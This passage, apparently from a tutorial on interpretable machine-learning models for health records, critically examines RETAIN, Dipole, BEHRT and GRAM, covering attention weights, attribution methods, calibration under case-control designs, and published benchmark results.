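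Even when the chart of $\alpha$ ranks the visits correctly, the proportions can be far off. In the worked example, the second visit has four times the weight of the first, but its codes contribute 59 times as much (2.36 against 0.04). A visit with a large $\alpha$ could also have mostly negative contributions. To rank visits, it is better to add up the contributions of each visit's codes and leave $\alpha$ out of the display.

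### Results for heart failure

Choi and colleagues trained on 75% of the 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls, used 10% to choose settings such as the embedding size, and tested on the remaining 15%, about 4,900 patients including about 580 cases.

| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Code counts | 0.7900 |
| Network with one hidden layer | Code counts | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network | Sequence of visits | 0.8706 |
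| Recurrent network with non-recurrent visit weights | Sequence of visits | 0.8624 |
| Recurrent network with backward visit weights | Sequence of visits | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | Sequence of visits | 0.8705 |

The recurrent network's lead of 0.0001 over RETAIN is negligible because the standard deviations are around 0.01. On this task, RETAIN's simpler path from codes to prediction did not measurably reduce accuracy. RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the recurrent network, but training still took only five and a half minutes, compared with under two.

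The lead over logistic regression is large, at 0.08. A network with one hidden layer gained 0.036 from the same counts by allowing codes to interact, so at most 0.045 of the lead could come from the order of the visits. The counts covered the whole 18 months without distinguishing old codes from recent ones, so some of this remainder might disappear if the simpler models received separate counts for the last few months. Choi and colleagues did not try this or test boosted decision trees, which are usually the strongest models for tables of counts.

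For next-visit diagnoses, RETAIN's Recall@5 was 54.25%, slightly lower than the recurrent network's 55.18%. Logistic regression reached 43.15%, and the network with one hidden layer reached 50.72%.

Basic RETAIN uses the order of visits but not the time between them, so it treats two visits a week apart like two visits a year apart. Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which the recurrent networks receive the number of days since the first visit, on a logarithmic scale. Adding this input raised the AUC by 0.003. The timing affects only the weights, so the contribution formula still holds. *RetainVis* (2018) describes a variant of RETAIN that also uses time intervals, adds a second embedding for each code, and outperformed the original.

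### Why the predicted risks are too high

Choi and colleagues had about seven controls per case, so 11.8% of the patients in their data developed heart failure. This share depends on the study design and would have been 50% with one control per case. Training pushes the average predicted probability toward the share of cases in the data, so RETAIN's probabilities apply to a population in which about one person in eight is about to be diagnosed with heart failure, a share not found in any ordinary clinic.

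If the controls were a random sample of people without the disease, we could correct a predicted risk by rescaling its odds. The odds of heart failure in the data are 3,884 to 28,903, or 0.134. If the true rate among a clinic's patients is 1%, the true odds are 0.0101, about 13.3 times lower. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.25 has odds of 0.33. Dividing by 13.3 gives 0.025, so the corrected risk is about 2.4% instead of 25%.

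However, the controls were matched to the cases by age rather than sampled at random, so the model could not learn that heart failure becomes more common with age. It would give a man of 45 and a man of 80 with the same codes the same predicted risk, so no single correction factor can be right for both.

*Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes* (Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem for digestive tract cancers in younger adults. With ten matched controls per case, about 9% of patients in the training data had cancer, compared with 0.12% to 0.17% over two years in the full population. The models' uncorrected probabilities were far too high for later patients. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed rates, helped but did not fully solve the problem.

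The choice of dates can inflate AUC, even though AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of cases to controls. Choi and colleagues used the 18 months before each diagnosis, but a doctor seeing a patient doesn't know when, or whether, a diagnosis is coming. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, demonstrated the effect with childbirth, an extreme case they chose because its course is so well known. They trained models on one month of insurance claims from three months before delivery, when the women were already pregnant. The models did well on test data with the same design, but their performance collapsed when the task was to predict, from claims in January, who would give birth during the year.

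A recurrent network beat logistic regression on the first of these tasks and lost to it on the second. RETAIN's advantage over logistic regression comes entirely from data of the first kind. The effect is probably weaker for heart failure, because it develops more gradually than pregnancy. The RETAIN results don't show how much of the advantage would remain.

The difference can be large for chronic diseases too. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports an average AUC of 0.854 with a case-control design and 0.701 with a cohort design, which follows all eligible patients forward from a common starting point. The gap was almost as large at a second health system.

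Case-control data can still be useful for training. In the study by Fan and colleagues, two of the three types of model were best at identifying patients who later developed cancer when trained on case-control data with dates relative to the diagnosis. The three types largely agreed on the most important inputs when trained on cohort data, but with case-control data the ranking depended more on the type of model and the choice of dates. A list of risk factors from a model like RETAIN may therefore reflect the study design as well as the disease.

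### The illustrated patient

For the patient whose skin problems came before the heart problems, RETAIN predicted a heart failure risk of 0.2474, about twice the average in the data. According to the time axis in Choi and colleagues' chart, the last visit was on day 350 and the heart failure diagnosis was on day 354. By then the patient had three kinds of heart problem on record, and a doctor may already have suspected heart failure. The example shows that RETAIN can detect a diagnosis days away, which is less useful than a warning a year ahead.

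When the model received the same visits in reverse order, with the heart codes first and the skin codes last, the predicted risk fell to 0.09. Logistic regression on code counts would have given both versions the same risk, so this is good evidence that RETAIN uses the order of visits. The lower risk also makes medical sense, since old heart problems followed by a year of skin complaints should worry a doctor less than the reverse. However, a model with separate counts for recent and older codes would also have distinguished the two records.

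In a third version, Choi and colleagues added codes from day 219 onward for antiarrhythmics, which treat an irregular heartbeat, and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. The drug codes made negative contributions, and the risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. They conclude that "taking proper medications can help the patient in reducing their HF risk."

A negative contribution from a drug code means that, among patients with otherwise similar records, those with the code developed heart failure less often in the training data. The drug may have protected them, or they may have been different from the start. Adding the code to the model's input can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't test the effect of giving a patient the drug. For example, doctors avoid several antiarrhythmic drugs in patients whose hearts already pump weakly, because the drugs can be dangerous for them.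 A prescription would then be a sign that the patient's heart looked strong, and the model would learn to associate it with a lower risk even if the drug did nothing to prevent heart failure.

A drug code's contribution doesn't show whether the drug prevents or worsens a disease. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with well-controlled asthma would lose control of it. Inhalers were among the codes that most increased the predicted risk, and similar codes ranked high when the researchers trained RETAIN on the same task. Du and colleagues sensibly interpret this as a sign that patients who need more medication tend to have more severe asthma. If a negative contribution meant that heart drugs prevent heart failure, these positive ones would mean that inhalers make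 asthma worse.

In RETAIN's output, adding the drugs reduced the contributions of both dysrhythmia and valve disease at the last visit, but neither type of drug repairs a heart valve. The two diagnoses share the same visit weights, and new codes at a visit change those weights for everything recorded there. At least part of the fall in risk could come from this change in weights. The fall is also small, at 16% lower odds in one patient, with no estimate of the uncertainty. Finding out whether the drugs prevent heart failure would require a randomized trial, or at least a study that compares treated and untreated patients who were equally likely to get the drugs.

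### Later tests of RETAIN

Researchers later repeated the heart failure experiment on a much larger scale, with over 150,000 patients and more than a million controls from nearly 400 American hospitals in the Cerner Health Facts database. RETAIN's AUC was 0.82, against 0.79 for logistic regression, an advantage less than half the size of the one Choi and colleagues had found. Results varied between hospitals, but a model trained at one hospital lost only about 3.6% of its AUC on average when applied to others.

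RETAIN also outperformed logistic regression in *Integrating Drug Target Information in Deep Learning Models*, which predicted adverse events in patients with both post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. In *Comparing machine and deep learning models for pediatric anxiety classification*, Lee, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested RETAIN and Dipole on records from a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Among eight-year-olds, the AUC was 0.851 for RETAIN, 0.853 for Dipole and 0.817 for XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees.

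Lee and colleagues warn against directly comparing the attention models' better results with XGBoost's, because the attention models received each child's full history since birth, while XGBoost received only a single 30-day period. Their results also suggest that RETAIN can be unstable when data are scarce. In the smallest group, 930 two-year-olds, adding 17 facts about the neighborhood lowered RETAIN's AUC from 0.833 to 0.765.

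The asthma study by Du and colleagues is a fairer test, because all the models in the table below were given the same laboratory results, and the training sets ranged from about 20,000 to 50,000 patients. BERT-LER, the researchers' own model, is a transformer (a newer type of attention network) that had already been trained on millions of other patients' records.

| Asthma task (AUC) | RETAIN | Logistic regression | XGBoost | BERT-LER |
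|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.593 | 0.594 | 0.647 | 0.682 |
| Three possible outcomes | 0.544 | 0.603 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| Severe attack (exacerbation) | 0.650 | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.724 |

RETAIN came last on all three tasks, but it trailed logistic regression by more than the margin of error only on the second. Researchers who present a new model have a reason to make it look good, so they may not have spent much effort on tuning RETAIN. But they had no obvious reason to favor logistic regression over it.

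Du and colleagues also ran RETAIN on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists results for logistic regression and boosted trees on some of the same tasks, which allows a rough comparison:

| EHRSHOT task (AUC) | RETAIN | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
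| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Heart attack | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Celiac disease | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The numbers come from different research groups, and those for the rarer diseases have wide margins of error. The small dataset also disadvantages RETAIN, which has to learn its embeddings from scratch. Even so, boosted trees outperform RETAIN on every task, and logistic regression outperforms it on all but one.

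On EHRSHOT, RETAIN predicted the results of blood tests for anemia fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but Du and colleagues found that none of its most important inputs had a clear link to anemia. In the terms used for judging explanations, this one was not plausible, but it may still have been faithful if the model did rely on indirect signs.

### What a simpler model can do

Most papers on RETAIN compare it with logistic regression, which is not the strongest simple model. In *FoMoH* (2025), a benchmark of models for health records, both XGBoost and logistic regression were given counts of codes. For hypertension, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.731 and logistic regression reached 0.582. For ischemic stroke, the figures were 0.882 and 0.751. These gaps are larger than RETAIN's lead over logistic regression in the original heart failure study.

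Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, suggest that a model predicting outcomes from health records may need little information about time. They grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each category twice, once for the past year and once for everything before it. They did not test RETAIN, but they compared count-based models with a pretrained transformer and with a system in which one language model summarized the record and another predicted the outcome from the summary. In the comparison using each patient's earliest prediction date, the count-based models had the best AUC on five of eight EHRSHOT tasks and the language-model system had the best on the other three. The transformer did not have the best AUC on any task, although it received the full sequence of events.

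Gao and colleagues then used SHAP, an attribution method, to find which counts contributed most to their boosted trees' predictions. The top five all came from the past year. This result supports the assumption behind RETAIN's design that recent visits usually matter most, but it also means that two columns per category can capture much of the effect.

In a logistic regression, a code's contribution is its coefficient times its count, and the coefficient doesn't depend on the patient's other codes. Deleting the code changes the score by exactly that contribution. This isn't guaranteed in RETAIN, because deleting a code also changes the weights of the others. A developer should therefore first try logistic regression and boosted trees on counts from two or three time periods. If logistic regression predicts as well as RETAIN, as it did for two of the three asthma tasks, it is the better choice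 for anyone who wants to know why a patient's risk is high.

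## Reading attention in Dipole and in transformer models

RETAIN's risk score splits into one contribution per code because the codes enter it through weighted sums. In Dipole, Ma and colleagues apply attention to the hidden states of a recurrent network, so the explanation gives one weight per earlier visit and does not show how much each code contributed.

### How Dipole makes a prediction

Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ again be the vector of zeros and ones for visit $i$. Dipole embeds the visit as

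$$\mathbf{v}_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_v\,\mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{b}_v)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This step alone rules out a simple sum over codes. Suppose that in one dimension of the embedding, hypertension counts for 2 and diabetes for −3, and the constant is zero. A visit with hypertension gives 2, a visit with diabetes gives 0, and a visit with both also gives 0. How much hypertension adds depends on whether diabetes is there too.

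Two recurrent networks then process the visits, one from the first to the latest and the other from the latest back to the first. Each produces 256 numbers per visit, and Dipole joins the two lists into a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ of 512 numbers. To predict the visit after visit $t$, it gives each earlier state a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and computes a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{h}_i$$

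It then combines this sum with the latest state:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{W}_c[\mathbf{c}_t;\mathbf{h}_t])$$

The semicolon means placing one list after the other. A final layer computes a score for each category from $\mathbf{z}_t$, and softmax turns the scores into predictions for the next visit. The latest state $\mathbf{h}_t$ enters the prediction without any attention weight, and the explanation does not show how much the prediction depends on it and how much on the earlier visits.

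### Three ways to score an earlier visit

Ma and colleagues tried three rules for the score $s_{ti}$ of visit $i$:

- Location-based: $s_{ti} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i + b$
- General: $s_{ti} = \mathbf{h}_t^\top\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{h}_i$
- Concatenation-based: $s_{ti} = \mathbf{u}^\top\tanh(\mathbf{W}[\mathbf{h}_t;\mathbf{h}_i])$

The location-based rule scores each earlier state on its own, while the other two rules compare it with the latest state. For example, if the two earlier states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $\mathbf{w}$ = (1, 2) and $b$ = 0, the location-based scores are 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, whatever the latest state is. Under the general rule with the identity matrix, a latest state of (2, 0) gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a latest state of (0, 2) reverses them. The concatenation-based rule passes both states through a small network, which can represent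 more complicated relationships.

Ma and colleagues object that location-based attention, which RETAIN also uses, ignores the relationship between visits. This objection applies less to Dipole because its backward network starts at the latest visit, so every earlier state already contains some information about that visit.

That also makes the weights hard to interpret. In a record of five visits, the forward half of $\mathbf{h}_2$ depends on visits 1 and 2, and the backward half depends on visits 2 to 5. A large weight on $\mathbf{h}_2$ could therefore be due to something at visit 5. Even if the weight reflected visit 2 alone, it would not identify a code, because visits in the two datasets have about six codes on average and as many as 105.

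### Later visits during training

The backward network could also process visits that the model is supposed to predict. Ma and colleagues state that future visits are "only used when training the model" and that Dipole receives only past visits at test time. For example, a patient's third visit might record heart failure. If the backward network starts at the end of the record during training, it processes visit 3 before the model predicts that visit from visit 2, so $\mathbf{h}_2$ already contains the diagnosis. The model can then reduce its training error most easily by copying the diagnosis. At test time $\mathbf{h}_2$ contains no information from visit 3, so the attention weights apply to states with different contents from those in training.

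The results suggest that copying was not a large problem. The diabetes test had 65,975 predictions, about one for every visit after a patient's first, so most came from the middle of a record. If Dipole had received the later visits during the test, it should have been right nearly every time, but its accuracy was below 0.47. If it had mostly learned to copy during training, it should have done worse than a network that runs only forward, but it did better. The paper doesn't explain how training avoided this. Anyone rebuilding Dipole can avoid copying by restarting the backward network at the latest available visit for every prediction, in both training and testing. RETAIN does this, which slows its training.

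### Results on Medicaid claims

Both datasets come from Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. The general one covers 147,810 patients in 2011, with about 7 visits each. The other covers 22,820 patients with diabetes in 2012 and 2013, with about 20 visits each. Accuracy here is the share of the next visit's $n$ true categories that appear among the model's top $n$ guesses.

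| Model | Diabetes data | General data |
|---|---|---|
| Med2Vec (current visit only) | 0.4422 | 0.4582 |
| RETAIN | 0.4373 | 0.4668 |
| Forward network, no attention | 0.4336 | 0.4282 |
| Forward network, location-based attention | 0.4529 | 0.4627 |
| Forward network, general attention | 0.4566 | 0.4600 |
| Forward network, concatenation-based attention | 0.4572 | 0.4609 |
| Dipole, no attention | 0.4490 | 0.4593 |
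| Dipole, location-based | 0.4645 | 0.4811 |
| Dipole, general | 0.4466 | 0.4746 |
| Dipole, concatenation-based | 0.4653 | 0.4700 |

The best version of Dipole beat RETAIN by 2.8 percentage points on the diabetes data and by 1.4 on the general data. Ma and colleagues don't report margins of error or how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

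The location-based rule was best on the general data and practically tied for best on the diabetes data, even though it doesn't compare earlier visits with the latest one, which was supposed to be an advantage over RETAIN. On the diabetes data, general attention did slightly worse than no attention (0.4466 against 0.4490). Ma and colleagues don't discuss why. General attention has to learn a 512 by 512 matrix (262,144 numbers), while the location-based rule needs only 513 numbers, so the smaller diabetes dataset may not have had enough patients to learn the matrix well.

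Med2Vec, an earlier model that predicts the next visit from the current one alone, came within 2.3 points of the best version of Dipole on both datasets and beat RETAIN on one of them. Most of what these models can predict thus seems to come from the latest visit. Dipole assigns attention weights only to earlier visits, which seem to matter less for the prediction.

Dipole's lead also depends on the number of guesses. With 5 guesses on the general data, location-based Dipole scored 0.5791 and the forward network with the same kind of attention scored 0.5579. With 30 guesses, the forward network was slightly ahead, at 0.8496 against 0.8475.

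Ma and colleagues also tested their claim that reading a record in both directions helps when the record is long. They compared Dipole without attention to the forward network, and Dipole's lead grew with the number of visits. The forward network's accuracy fell for patients with many visits in the general data, as they expected, but rose in the diabetes data. The general data cover a single year, so patients with many visits were probably also sicker, with a wider range of diagnoses to predict. That wider range, as well as the length of the records, may have made prediction harder.

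### The example patient's weights

For the patient with hypertension and later diabetes, concatenation-based Dipole produced the attention weights 0.2386, 0.0824, 0.3028 and 0.3762. In the formula, these apply to the states of visits 1 to 4. Ma and colleagues assign them to visits 2 to 5 because they regard each state as an estimate of the next visit.

| Weight | Visit according to the formula | Visit according to Ma and colleagues |
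|---|---|---|
| 0.2386 | 1: digestive and chest symptoms, screening, hypertension | 2: hypertension |
| 0.0824 | 2: hypertension | 3: disorder of fat metabolism, low blood pressure |
| 0.3028 | 3: disorder of fat metabolism, low blood pressure | 4: hypertension, preventive measures |
| 0.3762 | 4: hypertension, preventive measures | 5: diabetes |

The right-hand column looks sensible for a patient whose next visit records diabetes and hypertensive heart disease, because diabetes has the largest weight and low blood pressure the smallest. In the middle column, the visit with hypertension alone has the smallest weight, low blood pressure has the second largest, and diabetes has none. Shifting the same four weights by one visit is enough to make them look plausible or odd. Since every state covers the whole record, neither column is strictly correct.

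The weights are also fairly even. Equal weights across the four states would be 0.25 each, and the largest weight is only one and a half times that. Ma and colleagues conclude that the second, fourth and fifth visits "significantly contribute" to the prediction, but the second visit's weight is below 0.25. They did not delete a visit and rerun the model to test whether the prediction depended on that visit.

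### What the expert review consisted of

According to the paper's abstract, medical experts confirmed Dipole's representations of medical codes. These are the embeddings, so the experts' review is not evidence about the attention weights. Ma and colleagues chose 6 of the 256 embedding dimensions and listed the ten diagnosis codes with the largest values in each. They matched each list to a known complication of diabetes, citing the American Diabetes Association. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part, their specialties, what they were asked to judge or how often they disagreed.

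Some of the lists of codes are convincing. Dimension 142 contains four kinds of hypertensive disease and several kidney disorders. Dimension 10, which the Dipole paper describes as eye complications and Alzheimer's disease, contains glaucoma, cataract, blindness and dementia, but also broken foot bones, psoriasis, rheumatoid arthritis and an overactive thyroid. All the patients in this dataset had diabetes, which has many complications, so a random list of common codes might also have looked like a list of complications. The embeddings came from the version with general attention, which did worse on these data than the version without attention.

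A later study, *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020), documented its review better. For each of the 87 diseases that at least 1% of its patients had, the study found the ten diseases with the most similar embeddings and compared these lists with a clinical researcher's judgment. The overlap was about 76%. The review still relied on one person's view, and it assessed the plausibility of the embeddings, not the explanation of any prediction.

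### Transformers over medical codes

BEHRT is a transformer, a network that uses attention throughout and has no recurrent part. It adapts the language model BERT by treating diagnoses as words and visits as sentences. The record becomes a sequence with one token for each diagnosis, a marker between visits and a special token at the start. Each diagnosis token also includes the patient's age and the position of the visit.

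For each token, the model computes attention weights over all the tokens in the record and updates the token's embedding with a weighted sum. One set of weights is called a *head*. Each layer has several heads in parallel and starts from the output of the previous layer. The model predicts from the final embedding of the start token, which contains information from the whole record.

Li and colleagues first trained BEHRT on the records of 1.6 million British patients to fill in diagnoses hidden at random, and then trained it to predict future diagnoses. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true diagnoses ahead of false ones. For the next visit, BEHRT scored 0.462 and RETAIN scored 0.382, although they had given RETAIN the patient's sex, the timing of visits and bidirectional networks. For diseases new to the patient, the scores fell to 0.216 for BEHRT and 0.108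 for RETAIN. Much of both models' success therefore came from predicting diseases the patient already had, but BEHRT's relative lead was larger for new ones.

BEHRT's vocabulary had 301 disease groups, while the later Med-BERT (2021) used 82,000 ICD codes from 20 million patients, according to *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction*. *ExBEHRT* (2023) describes Med-BERT's second training task, predicting whether a patient had ever spent more than a week in the hospital. *CORE-BEHRT* (2024) names BEHRT and Med-BERT as the foundation of many later models, including a version for very long histories.

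Some later models did not need millions of patients. *Multimodal BEHRT* (Mbaye, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) combined structured data with doctors' notes for about 15,000 breast cancer patients in Paris. The model predicted survival without relapse three years after surgery with an AUC of 0.77, against 0.67 for a standard prognostic index. The test set had only 520 patients, about 32 of whom had relapsed or died, so the model's AUC had a wide uncertainty range (0.70 to 0.84).

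A transformer has no single attention weight for each code, and it has far too many weights to show to a doctor. BEHRT has 6 layers with 12 heads each, or 72 sets of weights. BERT-LER, the asthma model of Du and colleagues, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 sets. For a record of 512 tokens, the longest BERT-LER can take, each set has 262,144 weights, which makes nearly 38 million in total.

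Li and colleagues displayed weights from the last layer only. For one patient, these weights linked rheumatoid arthritis strongly to later disorders of the tendons and joint linings, which is medically reasonable. But by the last layer, the embedding for "rheumatoid arthritis" has already absorbed information from other diagnoses five times. The weights also connect diagnoses with one another and don't show what raised the predicted risk of any disease.

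Recent studies therefore often use an attribution method, which assigns each input a share of a trained model's prediction. Two such methods are common for transformers that take medical codes as input.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method compares the patient's input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input chosen to be uninformative, such as all zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each input along the way:

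$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The derivative measures how much the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly, and $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ for diabetes and $x_2$ for hypertension, and its risk score is $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. Diabetes alone gives a score of 1, hypertension alone gives 0, and both together give 3. The derivatives are $1 + 2x_2$ for diabetes and $2x_1$ for hypertension. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $a$, so

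$$\text{IG}_{\text{diabetes}} = \int_0^1 (1+2a)\,da = 2, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{hypertension}} = \int_0^1 2a\,da = 1$$

The attributions add up to 3, as they should. The method gives each disease half of the 2 points that come from having both. Deleting one code at a time would give different values, because the score falls by 3 without diabetes and by 2 without hypertension.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a patient with hypertension alone, whose score is also 0, diabetes receives all 3 points and hypertension none. Both results are correct, but the first is relative to a patient with neither disease and the second to a patient with only hypertension.

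For a real network, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at a number of points. With four points in the example ($a$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the attributions are 2.25 and 1.25, which add up to 3.5 instead of 3. With 50 points, they add up to 3.04. Comparing the total with the change in output is an easy way to check whether there are enough points.

Integrated gradients give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function, even if the networks are built differently. RETAIN's visit weights can differ between models that make identical predictions. RETAIN's formula also holds the attention weights fixed, while integrated gradients let them vary and so include a code's effect on the weights of other codes.

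A record either contains a diagnosis code or doesn't, so researchers apply the method to the embeddings and add up the attributions over all the numbers in a token's embedding. Most points on the line then correspond to no real code, and the model may behave strangely there.

Researchers also have to decide what to leave in the baseline. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, keeps each token's visit number and date in the baseline and removes only the code, so the attributions concern the codes and not their timing. The paper warns that the attributions describe the model's reasoning and not a patient's absolute risk.

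### Gradient-weighted attention

The other method starts from the attention weights themselves. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed it for models of images and text. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if that weight rose slightly. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

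$$\bar{\mathbf{A}} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla\mathbf{A} \odot \mathbf{A})^+$$

Multiplying a weight of 0.6 by a gradient of 0.1 gives 0.06, and multiplying a weight of 0.2 by a gradient of 0.5 gives 0.10. The token with the smaller weight ranks higher because the output is more sensitive to it.

To follow information through the layers, the method keeps a table $\mathbf{R}$ of how relevant each token is to each other token. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates the table:

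$$\mathbf{R} \leftarrow \mathbf{R} + \bar{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{R}$$

After the last layer, the row for the start token has one number per code. Unlike integrated gradients, these numbers don't add up to the prediction. They also can't show that a code lowered the risk, because the method discards negative products.

Gradient-weighted attention, however, ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). These two were the most faithful of the six methods the paper compared on hospital data. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides gradient-weighted attention in a free toolkit for clinical models, but it works only with models that give the toolkit access to certain internal parts.

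### An asthma model explained with integrated gradients

Du and colleagues trained BERT-LER on records from about half of a database of 75 million patients and then on the asthma tasks. BERT-LER's vocabulary has about 153,500 tokens for diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests and demographic facts, compared with RETAIN's 615 inputs. Each laboratory result also has one of ten levels, from the lowest tenth of patients to the highest.

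They used three kinds of baseline. For diagnoses and drugs, the baseline is an embedding of zeros, which represents the absence of the code. For age and sex, they used the average embedding of each category, because every record contains both and absence would not be neutral. For the level of a laboratory result, they used the middle of the range. An attribution for a diagnosis therefore compares having the code with not having it, while an attribution for sex compares the patient with an average over the recorded options. Du and colleagues rank both in one list, which mixes different comparisons.

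To rank tokens for the whole test set, they averaged each token's attributions and multiplied the average by $1 - k/n$ to lower the scores of rare tokens, where $n$ is the token's number of occurrences and $k$ is a chosen minimum. With $k = 30$, a code that occurs 60 times loses half its score, and one that occurs 3,000 times loses 1%. This removes noise, but also any rare code that the model relies on heavily.

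Besides inhalers, the tokens that most increased the predicted risk of losing control of asthma included codes for asthma of various severities, the asthma drug montelukast, obesity and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Du and colleagues note that most of these match clinical expectations and that XGBoost ranked similar tokens highly.

The study's design accounts for part of this list. Patients counted as having lost control of their asthma if, among other criteria, they had two outpatient visits with an asthma code or six prescriptions for a rescue inhaler during the following year. Patients who met these criteria without having a severe attack made up 85% of the positive cases in the test set. Earlier asthma codes and inhaler prescriptions therefore predict an outcome that is partly defined by later ones. Every patient in the study also had an asthma diagnosis and a prescription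 for a controller drug, so the baseline of zeros represents someone who could not have been in the study.

COPD should not have been on the list, because Du and colleagues excluded patients with evidence of COPD before the date of prediction and state that the model received nothing recorded after that date. Perhaps their exclusion rule required more than one code, or some codes were recorded on that date. They don't mention the conflict and interpret COPD's high rank as a sign that the model agrees with medical knowledge.

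The age result has a similar problem. The group aged 10 to 19 had a lower predicted risk, which Du and colleagues relate to studies of adolescents. But their study excluded anyone under 18, so unless the model received ages from an earlier date, this group contains only 18- and 19-year-olds.

Some of the laboratory findings are hard to reconcile. Higher blood urea nitrogen and higher eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, both went with a lower predicted risk. Du and colleagues suggest that patients with healthy kidneys tend to be healthier overall. That fits the eGFR result, but urea nitrogen usually rises when the kidneys fail. Du and colleagues warn that the laboratory findings may reflect where and why a doctor ordered a test, and should serve only as hypotheses.

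In a separate task, predicting blood tests for anemia, the drug hydroxyurea strongly predicted an abnormal result. Du and colleagues found little support for this link in the literature. But doctors prescribe hydroxyurea for sickle cell disease, which itself causes anemia, so the drug may simply have been a marker for that disease.

The large vocabulary also splits the explanation across related codes. Albuterol, a common inhaler drug, appears under several codes, depending on the product and on whether the record came from a prescription or a pharmacy, and each code is ranked separately. Du and colleagues recommend interpreting such codes together. Grouping the codes before training would have solved this, but would have hidden differences between products. Adding up the attributions of related codes after training lets readers examine the codes separately or together, and the sum is meaningful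 because integrated gradients are additive.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the explanations by their agreement with medical knowledge and did not measure faithfulness. One of their experiments provides indirect evidence of what the model used. They trained a version that received the laboratory tests without the results. Its AUC for predicting low blood sodium fell from 0.867 to 0.698, so the full model must have relied heavily on the results for this task. For loss of asthma control, the AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.676, which is within the margin of error. For that task, the model may hardly have needed the laboratory values that Du and colleagues interpret.

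## Building code representations from a hierarchy with GRAM

RETAIN, Dipole and BEHRT learn the embedding of a code only from patients who have that code. Grouping codes into broader categories helps with rare codes, but the developer has to choose the level of detail before training. Choi and colleagues designed GRAM (Graph-based Attention Model) to set this level for each code during training, so that a rare code can take most of its embedding from the categories above it while a common code relies mostly on its own.

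### How GRAM computes an embedding

Every code and every ancestor in the hierarchy has a *basic embedding*, a list of a few hundred numbers. Let $A(i)$ be the set containing code $i$ and all its ancestors. For 401.9, this set contains the code itself, its three CCS categories and the root, the single point above all categories.

A small network scores the code against each member $j$ of the set:

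$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{u}^\top\tanh\left(\mathbf{W}[\mathbf{e}_i;\mathbf{e}_j]+\mathbf{b}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the two basic embeddings. Choi and colleagues also tried a plain inner product of the two, which worked less well. Softmax over the whole set turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the code's final embedding is the weighted average of the basic embeddings:

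$$\mathbf{g}_i = \sum_{j\in A(i)} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

If a code has several parents, as in SNOMED CT, the sum covers the ancestors on every path to the root.

The rest of the model is an ordinary recurrent network. It adds up the final embeddings of the codes at each visit, applies tanh, processes the visits in order and predicts the next diagnoses or the onset of heart failure. Training adjusts the basic embeddings, the scoring network and the recurrent network together to reduce the prediction error, so the same code can have different weights in a heart failure model and a next-visit model. *SMI* (2026) instead combines embeddings from a frozen language model along a hierarchy, without training for a particular task.

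This design can help with rare codes because training updates a code's basic embedding only when a patient has that code, but updates an ancestor's whenever a patient has any code below it. If a code occurs 5 times and its 20 siblings occur 200 times each, training updates their parent's basic embedding using all 4,005 occurrences.

Choi and colleagues describe GRAM as taking a code's frequency into account, but frequency does not appear in these formulas, so it can only affect the result through training. For example, the basic embedding of a rare code may stay close to its random starting values, and the scoring network may learn to give the code's ancestors more weight when it receives such values.

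### Two sibling codes

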